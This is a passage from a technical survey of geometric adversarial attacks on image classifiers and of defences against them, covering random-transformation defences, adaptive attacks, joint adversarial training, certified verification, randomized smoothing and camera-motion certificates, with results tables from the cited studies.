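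Athalye and colleagues tested adversarially perturbed versions of 1,000 ImageNet photos on Inception v3. They scaled each one by a factor between 0.9 and 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees, shifted it, changed its brightness and added noise. Over 1,000 random draws of these transformations per photo, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average and the correct label 0.9% of the time. It classified the unperturbed photos correctly 70.0% of the time under the same transformations.

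The method also works on solid objects. The attacker simulates how an object would look from different directions and optimises its surface pattern. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photos and as a turtle in 2. The attack was less reliable on a printed baseball, which the classifier labelled as an espresso, the attacker's chosen label, in 59 photos and as a baseball in 10.

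A wider range of transformations generally forces attackers to make larger pixel changes, so random geometry could stop an attacker who must keep the changes very small. The perturbation also isn't guaranteed to work outside the range the attacker optimised over. But widening the range makes ordinary photos harder to classify too.

#### A defence with 80% accuracy

In 2020, Zeng, Qiu and colleagues proposed stochastic affine transformation in *A Data Augmentation-based Defense Method Against Adversarial Attacks in Neural Networks*. The method shifts each image by up to 16% of its width and height, rotates it by up to 4 degrees and rescales it by a factor between 0.84 and 1.16, drawing new random values every time. The network needs no retraining.

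Zeng and colleagues chose these limits by trying 1,331 combinations. They looked for the settings that changed the image most while keeping at least 95% accuracy on unperturbed photos. The chosen settings gave 98% accuracy on unperturbed photos that the undefended network had labelled correctly.

The next test of the defence used an adaptive attack called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the image through the defence as usual, but replaces the defence with a simpler function when computing the gradient. In this test, the replacement function returned the image unchanged. After 50 rounds, accuracy was about 80%, and the classifier never gave the attacker's chosen label.

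This is a poor approximation for a defence that moves the image. On a 299-pixel input, the random shift can reach 48 pixels. The gradient then describes how to change pixels in the shifted image, but the attacker applies those changes at the original positions. Zeng and colleagues attribute the result to the defence breaking the attack's assumption that the image barely changes.

The attacker does not need that assumption. Shifting, rotating and rescaling an image only take weighted averages of its pixels, so the attacker can compute the exact gradient for each transformation he samples and average the results. This method is called expectation over transformation, and Zeng and colleagues do not report testing their defence against it.

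The 96.4% success rate also came from an attack on Inception v3, over a much wider range of rotations than this defence uses. Although the zoom ranges only partly overlap and the two studies limit pixel changes differently, this result makes it unlikely that the 80% would hold in a direct re-test.

The test also used only 100 photos, so the margin of error on 80% is about eight points either way. It was fairly easy for the defence because every attack aimed for one specific wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. Zeng and colleagues state that the defence would work the same way against attacks that accept any wrong label, but they did not test this.

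#### Better attacks on random transformations

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) is a more elaborate defence from 2019. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes it as applying randomly selected transformations in random order, including zooming, swirling, noise and JPEG compression. Its creators tested it against an attack combining expectation over transformation with BPDA, which sounds like a thorough adaptive test.

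In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and attacked it again on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. They changed only how the attacker computes the gradient. Some transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient, so the researchers also tested BaRT without them.

| Gradient the attacker uses | Accuracy, full BaRT | Accuracy, BaRT without those transformations |
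|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| BPDA with a learned imitation of each transformation | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Pretend the image is unchanged | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradient where one exists, learned imitation elsewhere | 25.24% | not applicable |
| Exact gradient throughout | not applicable | 26.06% |

The learned imitation was worse than ignoring the transformations. One reason is that the small networks that imitated each transformation could compute an output pixel only from input pixels fewer than 11 positions away. A crop can move content much further than that in a 224-pixel image, so training could not have taught these networks to imitate it. An error in one imitation can also spoil the gradient for the whole chain.

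To test the defence fairly, Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest version they could. They used 33 types of transformation, five of them geometric, and ran an automatic search for settings that maximised accuracy under attack. The system averaged the network's probabilities over many transformed copies of each image.

The measured accuracy of this improved defence depended almost entirely on the attack:

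| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Ordinary expectation over transformation | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' improved attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

All the attacks average over random transformations. The improved one uses a different loss and a better method for choosing each step. Its creators explain its success by how much the gradient varies between random draws. When the gradient is very noisy, an attacker needs either many more draws or a method that copes with the noise.

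The defence remained unconvincing even after Sitawarin and colleagues trained the network on images from their own attack. On Imagenette, these images were too weak to help much. Results on CIFAR-10 were more promising but still worse than those of ordinary training against pixel perturbations without random transformations.

Earlier defences had failed in similar ways. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, a protection that better attacks could get around. Researchers began to use five warning signs from that work as a checklist. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defence can pass the checklist even when it appears robust only because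 its gradient is misleading.

A geometric attacker with three parameters can largely avoid this problem by using grid search, which doesn't need the gradient. A defence that only makes the gradient misleading therefore gives no protection against this search.

### Random choices in a defence against geometric attacks

Randomness can still confuse a grid search. Suppose the system votes over randomly rotated copies, as in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments. The same image may get the correct label on one try and a wrong one on the next. A tester who wants to know which transformations reliably fool the system should therefore look for

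$$\max_{t \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_{r} \; L\big(F_r(T(x;t)),\, y\big),$$

where $F_r$ is the defended system when its random choices are $r$. The maximum covers the attacker's choice of transformation, and the average covers the defender's random choices. This is the same idea as expectation over transformation, with a search over angles and shifts instead of pixel values.

Trying each transformation only once can make the defence look worse than it is. If the vote goes wrong by chance on one submission in a thousand, whatever the transformation, a grid of 775 submissions has a 54% chance of producing at least one error, even though no transformation fools the system reliably. Submitting each apparent success another twenty or fifty times would separate chance errors from real weaknesses.

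*Stochastic Security* (2020) studies a randomised defence against pixel perturbations and argues that a fair test has to target the defence's average output. Attackers often use 10 to 30 random draws, and the paper recommends using enough to estimate that average accurately before counting an attack as successful.

This is the right test if the system actually averages over many draws, or if the attacker needs a lasting effect. A road sign that a car misreads in one video frame out of a thousand may do no harm. But if one wrong answer opens a gate, even a fluke counts as a success, and an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly benefits from the randomness. The tester then has to report how the error rate grows with the number of tries.

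Randomness makes a defence harder to test, so it should serve a specific purpose. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* also concludes that adding randomness without a principled reason rarely helps a defence. Voting over small rotations has a principled reason, because the majority overrides isolated errors, but a fixed set of rotated copies could do the same job and would be easier to test.

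### Rotation combined with pixel noise

An attacker who can edit the image file can both move the content and change the pixel values. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that no single network can withstand both in a simple artificial problem. They find a similar but much milder conflict between the two kinds of robustness in real networks.

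#### Why the two kinds of robustness can conflict

In the artificial problem, each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature $x_0$ and a large number $d$ of weak features. The strong feature is close to $y$. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with an average of $y\eta$, where $\eta$ is a small number proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The weak features together are informative about the label, even though each provides almost no information alone.

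Pixel noise of size $2\eta$ can move the average of every weak feature from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$, so that together they point to the wrong label. The same noise barely affects the strong feature $x_0$, so a classifier that needs to withstand pixel noise should rely on that feature.

If the features form a grid, like pixels, the attacker can rotate or shift it. The weak features are interchangeable, so rearranging them has no effect. But the attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, where the classifier may not detect it among the noise. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, $N$ is 49. To withstand this attack, the classifier should ignore those positions and rely on the remaining weak features, which pixel noise can reverse.

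Tramèr and Boneh prove that for any classifier, the average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

The second term shrinks as $N$ grows, so with many possible positions no classifier can do much better than guessing.

The proof depends on assumptions that photos do not satisfy. Neighbouring pixels in a photo are related, and an object usually has many strong features that move together, such as the wheels and windows of a car. A network can recognise that arrangement in a new position. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their problem is much simpler than real data and that such attacks may be avoidable in practice.

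#### Training against both attacks

They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against pixel noise, against rotations up to 30 degrees with shifts up to 3 pixels, and against both. In the joint training shown below, the network learned from whichever attack gave the higher loss on each image. They tested on 1,000 images and searched the small rotations and shifts exhaustively.

| Dataset | Trained and tested on pixel noise | Trained and tested on rotation and shift | Trained on both, attacker picks either | Trained on both, attacker mixes them |
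|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.4% | 94.6% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.0% | about 82.6% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

Training against only one type of attack gave networks almost no protection against the other. Networks trained on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under pixel noise, while those trained on pixel noise had accuracy of about 0.2% on MNIST and 9% on CIFAR-10 under rotations and shifts.

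Joint training removed most of this weakness. If there were no conflict, accuracy against an attacker who can choose either attack could at best match accuracy against the harder attack alone, which was 91.4% on MNIST and 71.0% on CIFAR-10. The jointly trained networks fell short of this by 7.6 and 5.3 points. Conflict may not explain the whole shortfall, because the best case also requires both attacks to succeed on the same images.

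The mixed attack is more worrying. The attacker uses a share $\beta$ of his budget on geometry and the rest on noise. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, he may rotate the image by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and add half the usual pixel noise. Although each part is weaker, accuracy fell by another 21 points on MNIST and about 10 on CIFAR-10.

Mixing two kinds of pixel noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 3 points. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values, such a mixture is no stronger than the stronger of the two alone. This doesn't hold when mixing noise with a geometric change such as rotation, because rotating the image changes which weight applies to each part of it.

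Because the specialised networks had trained on each attack separately but never on mixtures, *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also compared ways of training against combined attacks. Its best method matched or beat the specialised networks on only one combination of pixel noise with rotation and shift, and fell short in the other settings. Alternating between attacks during training was important for getting a reasonable balance.

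Tramèr and Boneh also mention a shortcut that would give excellent average results against separate attacks but that an adaptive attacker could exploit. Rotated images in these tests have black corners, so a system could send images with black corners to the network trained on rotations and all others to the network trained on noise. An adaptive attacker would fill in the corners, or rotate the image slightly and add noise, to get the image sent to whichever network handled it worse.

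#### Balancing several kinds of robustness

Sun and colleagues tried to improve the balance by changing how much each attack counts during training. Their method, Pareto adversarial training, combines the losses on untouched images, pixel noise, separately moved pixels and affine transformations, and repeatedly adjusts the four weights so that no loss dominates. The trainer chooses how much robustness to seek in exchange for accuracy on untouched images.

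The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over several strengths of each attack.

| Training | Pixel noise | Separately moved pixels | Affine transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.82% | 9.34% | 57.28% |
| Pixel noise only | 70.24% | 72.29% | 18.94% |
| Both geometric attacks | 12.11% | 83.63% | 40.96% |
| Equal weight on each attack | 49.68% | 79.88% | 64.98% |
| Pareto training | 51.65% | 80.38% | 66.36% |

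Training on pixel noise greatly improved accuracy when the attacker moved pixels separately, but lowered it under affine transformations. So this training seems to conflict with robustness to transformations that move the whole image, while small local distortions behave more like pixel noise. Sun and colleagues found that networks trained on pixel noise depended on a few pixels around the outlines of objects, while those trained on affine transformations depended on pixels spread over the whole image. This difference is consistent with the accuracy results but doesn't prove what caused them.

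Pareto training beat equal weights by two points or less in each column. It helped more when Sun and colleagues trained with stronger pixel noise. Equal weights then reduced clean accuracy from 91.43% to 56.39%, while one setting of Pareto training kept it at 79.69%. That setting also did better than equal weights under affine transformations, but slightly worse under the other two attacks.

The results in the affine column are doubtful because these attacks followed the gradient. A standard CIFAR-10 network kept 57.28% accuracy under the gradient-based attack, but only 2.80% in Engstrom and colleagues' grid search and 5.9% in Tramèr and Boneh's. The attack ranges differ, but the large gap suggests that the gradient search missed many transformations that cause errors. It is also odd that training on both geometric attacks lowered accuracy under affine transformations by 16 percentage points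 compared with standard training.

The exhaustive searches don't show the same conflict on CIFAR-10. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, training on pixel noise slightly raised worst-case accuracy under rotations and shifts, from 5.9% to about 9%, and Engstrom and colleagues also found a slight rise. But accuracy was so low to begin with that it had little room to fall. The shortfall of five to eight points after joint training is clearer evidence of a conflict.

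### How researchers tested each defence

Few of the training and architecture defences have been tested against all the requirements above. The grid searches on networks trained for rotation and shift come closest, but they leave out zoom. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked networks with built-in rotation equivariance and found them significantly less vulnerable than ordinary ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

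In the table, "worst case" means worst-case accuracy, and "same label" means the share of images whose label stays the same, whether or not it is correct.

| Defence | Attack or test | Did the search target the defended model? | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on zoomed copies, Hu and Shi | Fixed zoom levels | No search reported | Ten zoom-in levels, probably up to 2.15 | Higher accuracy in a chart, no figures |
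| Random augmentation, Engstrom and colleagues | Grid of 775 | Yes | 30 degrees, 24 pixels, ImageNet | Worst case 31.42% to 32.90% |
| Worst-of-10 training, Engstrom and colleagues | Grid of 775 | Yes | Same | Worst case 31.42% to 52.76%, or 56.45% with voting |
| Worst-of-10 with a consistency penalty, Yang and colleagues | Grid of 775 | Yes | 30 degrees, 3 pixels, CIFAR-10 | Worst case 71.17% to 77.47% compared with no penalty |
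| Fine-tuning on small fooling transformations, Kanbak and colleagues | Gradient search | Yes | Smallest affine change that fools the network, CIFAR-10 | Invariance score 1.13 to 1.78 |
| Training on 24 transformations, Sehwag and colleagues | Worst-of-50 | Yes | Each transformation separately, ImageNet | Average worst case 21.4% to 50.0% |
| Blur before downsampling, Zhang | Random shifts | No search on ImageNet | Pairs of random positions, ImageNet | Same label 89.20% to 91.31% |
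| Adaptive polyphase sampling, Chaman and Dokmanić | Random circular shifts | No search, but the design guarantees the result | Whole-pixel shifts, ImageNet | Same label 80.39% to 100% |
| Alias-free vision transformer | Search of 169 circular shifts | Yes | 3 pixels in half-pixel steps, ImageNet | Worst case 71.3% to 81.1% |
| Choosing a standard crop, Shifman and Weiss | Worst crop shift | Yes | 9 pixels, ImageNet photos | Same label 84.16% to 89.88% |
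| Rotation-equivariant networks, Dumont and colleagues | Geometric attacks | Yes | MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Significantly less vulnerable than ordinary networks |

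## Guarantees that cover every transformation in a range

A certificate is a proof that a network labels an image correctly under every transformation in a given range, so even an attacker who knows the defence cannot find one in that range that causes an error. For photos, though, the certified ranges are narrow or few images can be certified. The best-performing method described here certifies 26.4% of ImageNet photos for magnifications between 0.7 and 1.3, a small part of the range that a zoom attack can use.

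### What a certificate guarantees

Let $f_y$ be the network's score for the correct label and $f_j$ its score for another label $j$. A certificate for image $x$ and attack range $S$ proves that

$$\min_{t \in S} \big[ f_y(T(x;t)) - f_j(T(x;t)) \big] > 0 \quad \text{for every } j \neq y.$$

Nobody can compute this minimum exactly for a large network. A verifier, the software that looks for the proof, instead computes a number guaranteed to be no higher than the minimum. If that number is positive, the image is certified. If it is negative, the case is undecided, as Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*. Some transformation in the range may cause an error, or the estimate may be too low.

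Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the true worst-case accuracy, while a grid search or any other attack gives an upper limit. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) certified 58.8% of CIFAR-10 photos for zooms of up to 30% in or out, and accuracy under its strongest attack was 67.0%. The network's true worst-case accuracy is almost certainly between those two figures.

The guarantee covers only the transformations in its stated range. A certificate for rotations up to 30 degrees does not cover a rotation of 31 degrees, or one of 10 degrees combined with a slight zoom. It also assumes a particular way of computing the transformed image, such as bilinear interpolation with black corners, so it does not hold if an attacker fills the corners with something else.

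A certificate also applies to only one photo. In a test, the verifier starts from the original image and its correct label, but a system in use receives only the image the attacker has already transformed, without a label. Certified accuracy on a test set therefore estimates how often the network withstands such attacks on similar photos, but it does not show whether a particular incoming image is safe.

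### Putting limits on every pixel

The most direct verifiers compute the lowest and highest value each pixel can take under any transformation in the range, then propagate these bounds through the network.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 3-by-3 image zoomed in or out by up to 2%. The top-left pixel has a value of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the zoom, its value is a weighted sum of the old value, with a weight between 0.96 and 1, and the values of its neighbours to the right (0.50) and below (0.53), each with a weight between 0 and 0.02. Adding the smallest and largest possible contributions gives limits of 0.53 and 0.57 for the new value.

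These limits are safe but too wide, because the interval calculation takes the maximum of each weight separately, as if all the maximums could occur at the same zoom. The pixel's value never actually rises above 0.55, because a neighbour gains weight only when the pixel itself loses some.

The limits get even looser as they pass through the network. Suppose a neuron subtracts the top-middle pixel, which has limits of 0.49 and 0.51, from the top-left one. Interval arithmetic puts the result between 0.02 and 0.08. The true result stays between about 0.04 and 0.05, because one zoom factor determines both pixels. After many layers, the limits on the final scores can overlap even though no zoom in the range changes the label.

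A simple remedy is to divide the range into small pieces and certify each one. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, Yang, Laurel and colleagues used 240 pieces, each a quarter of a degree wide. For larger photos and rotations of up to 5 degrees, they used 10,000 pieces. The pieces leave no gaps, unlike the points of a grid search, because each piece includes every angle between its ends.

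#### Limits that follow the transformation

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues had taken another approach in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). Their method, DeepG, replaces the fixed limits with linear functions of the transformation's parameters. If $\kappa$ is the list of parameters and $G(\kappa)$ the resulting value of one pixel, DeepG looks for coefficients such that

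$$\underline{w}^{\top}\kappa + \underline{b} \;\le\; G(\kappa) \;\le\; \overline{w}^{\top}\kappa + \overline{b} \quad \text{for every } \kappa \text{ in the range.}$$

Two pixels that brighten together as the image rotates now stay linked through $\kappa$, so much of the uncertainty cancels when a neuron subtracts one from the other. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes how DeepG then passes these limits to DeepPoly, an existing verifier that accepts linear constraints.

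A straight line still fits most pixels badly. When a photo turns, the content under a pixel may go from black to white to grey. Batten and colleagues therefore use several lines at once:

$$\max_{j=1,\dots,q}\{\underline{w}_j^{\top}\kappa + \underline{b}_j\} \;\le\; G(\kappa) \;\le\; \min_{j=1,\dots,q}\{\overline{w}_j^{\top}\kappa + \overline{b}_j\}.$$

To find the lower lines, the method computes the pixel's value at randomly chosen parameters and divides the range into $q$ parts. For each part, it fits a line as close as possible to the samples in that part while staying below all samples in the range.

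A line that is below all the samples may still cross the true curve between two of them. The last step closes this gap with a Lipschitz constant, a limit $L$ on how fast a quantity can change. Let $J(\kappa)$ be the amount by which the line rises above the true pixel value. For a single parameter between $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$,

$$J(\kappa) \;\le\; J\!\left(\frac{\kappa_1+\kappa_2}{2}\right) + \frac{L}{2}(\kappa_2-\kappa_1).$$

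For example, suppose $J$ is 0.02 in the middle of an interval one degree wide and can change by at most 0.1 per degree. Then $J$ is at most 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 anywhere in the interval. Halving the interval shrinks the second term from 0.05 to 0.025. The algorithm keeps splitting until the upper limit on $J$ is close enough to the largest value it has found. It then lowers the whole line by that limit, which puts the line below the true curve at every parameter, including those the algorithm never tried.

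On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Batten and colleagues settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods did. The networks were the same, so the improvement comes entirely from tighter bounds, and some images that earlier verifiers left undecided were already safe.

### Training a network that is easier to certify

A defender can also change the network so that loose limits are good enough. Yang, Laurel and colleagues built a verifier fast enough to run during training, and added its result to the loss:

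$$a\,L\big(f_w(T(x;t)),\,y\big) + (1-a)\,L\big(\hat{f}_w(T(x;[t-\nu,\,t+\nu])),\,y\big).$$

The first term is ordinary augmentation with a random transformation $t$. The second uses a small interval around $t$, where $\hat{f}_w$ is a pessimistic output that combines the lowest possible score for the correct label with the highest possible score for every other label. The weight $a$ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, so the network first learns to classify and then to keep the limits on its scores tight.

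They tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has small photos in 200 categories. All ranges below extend in both directions.

| Dataset | Attack range | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30 degrees | 99.1% | 94.2% | 0.0005 seconds |
| MNIST | Shifts up to 2 pixels | 99.2% | 89.8% | 0.009 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10 degrees | 80.5% | 63.2% | 0.5 seconds |
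| CIFAR-10 | Zoom up to 1% and rotation up to 1 degree, with small changes in contrast and brightness | 71.3% | 42.3% | 2.7 seconds |
| Tiny ImageNet | Zoom up to 2% | 33.1% | 21.3% | 0.2 seconds |
| Tiny ImageNet | Rotation up to 5 degrees | 32.2% | 17.4% | 1.0 seconds |

The results for digits are excellent, but those for Tiny ImageNet are of little practical use. The network's input is 56 pixels wide, so a 2% zoom moves even the content at the edge by only about half a pixel, and the network that withstands this zoom mislabels two thirds of unaltered photos.

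DeepG took 78 seconds for each CIFAR-10 photo with rotations up to 10 degrees, so it was tested on only 100 photos. It certified 65 of them, on a network trained against pixel perturbations with augmentation. Certified training reached the same 65% on those photos, with higher clean accuracy and in less than a hundredth of the time per image.

A test on driving scenes shows that a failed proof can be weak evidence of a real failure. The network predicts a steering angle from images that an attacker can rotate by up to 2 degrees. After training with random augmentation alone, its average error on untouched images was 6.07 degrees, but the verifier could not rule out any angle across the full 180-degree span. After certified training, the average error was 5.36 degrees and the certified limits were 5.43 degrees apart on average. A 2-degree tilt is very unlikely to make the first network steer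 in every possible direction, so the wide span shows that its limits were too loose to be informative.

### Smoothing the classifier

Limits on pixel values become looser as networks get deeper, which makes this approach hard to use on ImageNet. Li and colleagues avoid the network's inner workings with transformation-specific smoothing, which makes many randomly altered copies of an image and outputs the label with the highest average probability. This resembles the voting that Engstrom and colleagues tested, but it comes with a limit on how much an attacker can change the average.

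#### Why the argument works for shifts

Suppose the system averages over random shifts with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels. If the attacker has already shifted the image, the system averages over much the same set of shifted images, only centred on a different position. The two bell curves overlap, so the average probabilities cannot differ by much. The label is certain to stay the same if the attacker's shift $\delta$ satisfies

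$$|\delta| < \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower limit on the average probability of the top label, $p_B$ is an upper limit on that of every other label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma = 30$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guarantee extends to 38 pixels.

Li and colleagues used $\sigma = 30$ on ImageNet and certified 50.0% of photos for shifts of up to 100 pixels with mirrored edges. By the formula, certifying a photo for shifts that large requires the correct label to have an average probability of about 99.96% across random shifts. Many photos miss this threshold even though the classifier is right on nearly all of their random shifts.

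#### Why it fails for rotation and zoom

The argument requires that two transformations in a row equal a single larger one. Rotating a photo twice by 15 degrees gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30 degrees, because the software interpolates twice, and the same is true of zooming. The copies made from an attacked image therefore differ slightly from those made from the original, so the argument from the overlap of the two bell curves does not apply to them.

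For rotation and zoom, Li and colleagues smooth with random pixel noise instead of random geometry. They pick $N$ evenly spaced zoom factors $t_1, \dots, t_N$ from the range and produce the zoomed image for each. Averaging over noisy copies gives each of these images a safe distance, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The label is certain to stay the same for any image within that distance. The smallest of the safe distances is

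$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\min_{i}\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(p_A^{(i)}\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(p_B^{(i)}\big)\Big).$$

It remains to show that every zoom in between produces an image close to one of the $N$ samples. The largest gap is

$$M = \max_{t \in S}\,\min_{i}\,\big\|T(x;t) - T(x;t_i)\big\|_2.$$

If all $N$ images get the correct label and $M < R$, every zoom in the range gets it too.

Computing $M$ requires another Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the image changes as the zoom changes. Li and colleagues place a second, finer set of zooms between each pair of neighbours and use the constant to cover the zooms between those. This step only compares images, so it takes little compute. For rotations on CIFAR-10, they used 556 angles with 200 finer steps for each. With a single set of angles at the finer spacing, the network would have had to classify noisy copies at about 111,000 angles.

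Black borders cause sudden jumps in pixel values, which a Lipschitz constant cannot bound. For zooming, the method lists the zoom factors where a jump occurs and treats them separately. For rotation, it blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which discards about 21% of a square photo.

The probabilities come from sampling up to 10,000 noisy copies at each zoom factor, so the guarantee is statistical. Li and colleagues set the chance of a false certificate at 0.1%. Yang, Laurel and colleagues argue that any such chance may be unacceptable in applications like self-driving, and their own certificates don't depend on sampling.

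#### What it achieves against zoom

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset with zooms of up to 30% in or out. They also attacked the smoothed network and an ordinary one, using random search and gradient-based search.

| Dataset | Certified accuracy | Smoothed network under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.2% | 99.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.8% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
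| ImageNet | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

DeepG certified 85.0% of the digits over the same range and none of the CIFAR-10 photos, so smoothing extended the guarantees a long way.

On ImageNet, however, the ordinary network did better under attack than the defended one. The noise is to blame. It reduces accuracy on unaltered photos from 74.4% to 50.8%, which is more than the defence gains. Less noise gives better clean accuracy but hardly any certificates, while too much noise lowers both:

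| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy, ImageNet | Certified accuracy, zoom up to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.50 | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| 1.00 | 33.8% | 17.4% |

The comparison with the ordinary network may understate the benefit of smoothing, because a finer search might lower the ordinary network's 49.8%, while no search can push the smoothed network's accuracy below about 26%. A defender who chooses smoothing gives up a good deal of everyday accuracy for that guarantee.

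Results for rotation are similar. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on ImageNet, the smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 30.4%. Its accuracy under attack was 37.8%, nearly the same as the ordinary network's 37.0%.

Smoothing looks better when the attacker combines transformations. With zooms and brightness changes of up to 30% and a little pixel noise, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 22.6%. Under attack, the smoothed network was 35.6% accurate and the ordinary one only 4.8%. However, the test allows so little noise that an attacker could use all of it by changing a single colour value of one pixel by 5% of its range. The certificate therefore does not cover the mixed attacks of Tramèr and Boneh, which used far more noise.

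### When the camera moves

Rotation and zoom transform a flat image. Turning a camera sideways or moving it forward also changes the perspective, so describing how the pixels move requires a different model.

Hanjiang Hu, Zuxin Liu and colleagues extended smoothing to camera motion in 2022 with a method that averages the classifier's output over random camera movements. A 2023 follow-up, pixel-wise smoothing, adds the randomness to the pixels instead. Durand and colleagues point out that this work requires a point cloud of the scene, which is a 3D map of measured points. Software can use the map to compute what the camera would see from a new position, including how near and far objects shift by different amounts. Such a map is feasible for a robot that works in one room, but not for a car, which would need an up-to-date map of every pedestrian and parked van.

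#### Certificates for flat surfaces

Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, avoid the map by assuming that the scene is flat. Road markings, traffic signs and runways roughly fit this description. The homography between two views of a flat surface is

$$H = K\Big(R - \frac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\Big)K_0^{-1}.$$

The matrices $K_0$ and $K$ contain the focal length and image centre for the first and second views. $R$ and $t$ now stand for the camera's rotation and movement, while $n$ and $d$ give the direction and distance of the surface. To find where a point $(u, v)$ goes, one multiplies $(u, v, 1)$ by $H$ and divides the first two entries of the result by the third.

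The formula also describes zooming a lens, which changes only $K$, and moving a camera straight towards a sign that faces it, which enlarges the sign in the same way. Moving forward over the ground has a different effect, because the near part of the ground grows faster in the image than the far part.

Durand and colleagues assume that both views come from the same camera at the same focal length, so their certificates cover camera movement but not lens zoom. They also assume that the surface is flat, that software has removed any lens distortion, and that nothing comes between the camera and the surface as the view changes. If the camera only rotates, $t$ is zero and the formula holds for any scene, flat or not.

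#### The Lipschitz step

The verifier follows the procedure of Batten and colleagues, but the division in the homography makes it harder to limit how fast a pixel can change. When the camera turns sideways by an angle $\psi$, the content of a pixel in column $u$ comes from column

$$u_0(\psi) = x_c + f\cdot\frac{f\sin\psi + (u-x_c)\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi}$$

of the original image, where $x_c$ is the central column. At an angle where the denominator is zero, the position runs off to infinity and no Lipschitz constant exists.

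In the images tested, this happens only at angles between 72 and 90 degrees, far outside the range to certify. For smaller angles, the rate of change is

$$\frac{du_0}{d\psi} = \frac{f\,\big[f^2 + (u-x_c)^2\big]}{\big[f\cos\psi - (u-x_c)\sin\psi\big]^2}.$$

To find the maximum rate of change for the columns, the verifier needs to check only the two ends of the range and one angle it can compute directly. It does the same for the rows. It then multiplies these rates by the steepest brightness change between neighbouring pixels and allows for the slope of the fitted line to get the constant $L$.

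#### Results on standard networks

Durand and colleagues tested networks from an annual verification competition on 100 images each of digits, CIFAR-10 photos and German traffic signs. The numbers are the percentage of images certified. Each range runs from zero to the stated limit in one direction only.

| Camera movement | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls by up to 5 degrees | 61% | 69% | 0% |
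| Tilts up or down by up to 5 degrees | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Turns sideways by up to 5 degrees | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Moves along its line of sight by up to 1 metre | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Moves sideways by up to 1 metre | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Moves vertically by up to 1 metre | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The row for movement along the line of sight is the closest to a zoom, but its distance in metres is not literal. The calculation treats every picture as if it lay on the ground below the camera, and the effect of moving one metre depends on the assumed camera height.

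The verifier's success rate drops quickly as movements get larger. For sideways turns of digits, the certified share fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10 degrees. The true curves of pixel values bend more over a wide range, so straight lines fit them less well. Durand and colleagues mention the usual remedy of splitting the range, which takes more computation.

They read the zeros for traffic signs as evidence that these networks are brittle, which is plausible, but the zeros do not prove it. The verifier ran out of time in 178 of the 600 traffic-sign cases. Even when it finishes and finds an image that changes the label, that image may lie between the upper and lower limits although no camera movement could produce it.

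#### The runway classifier

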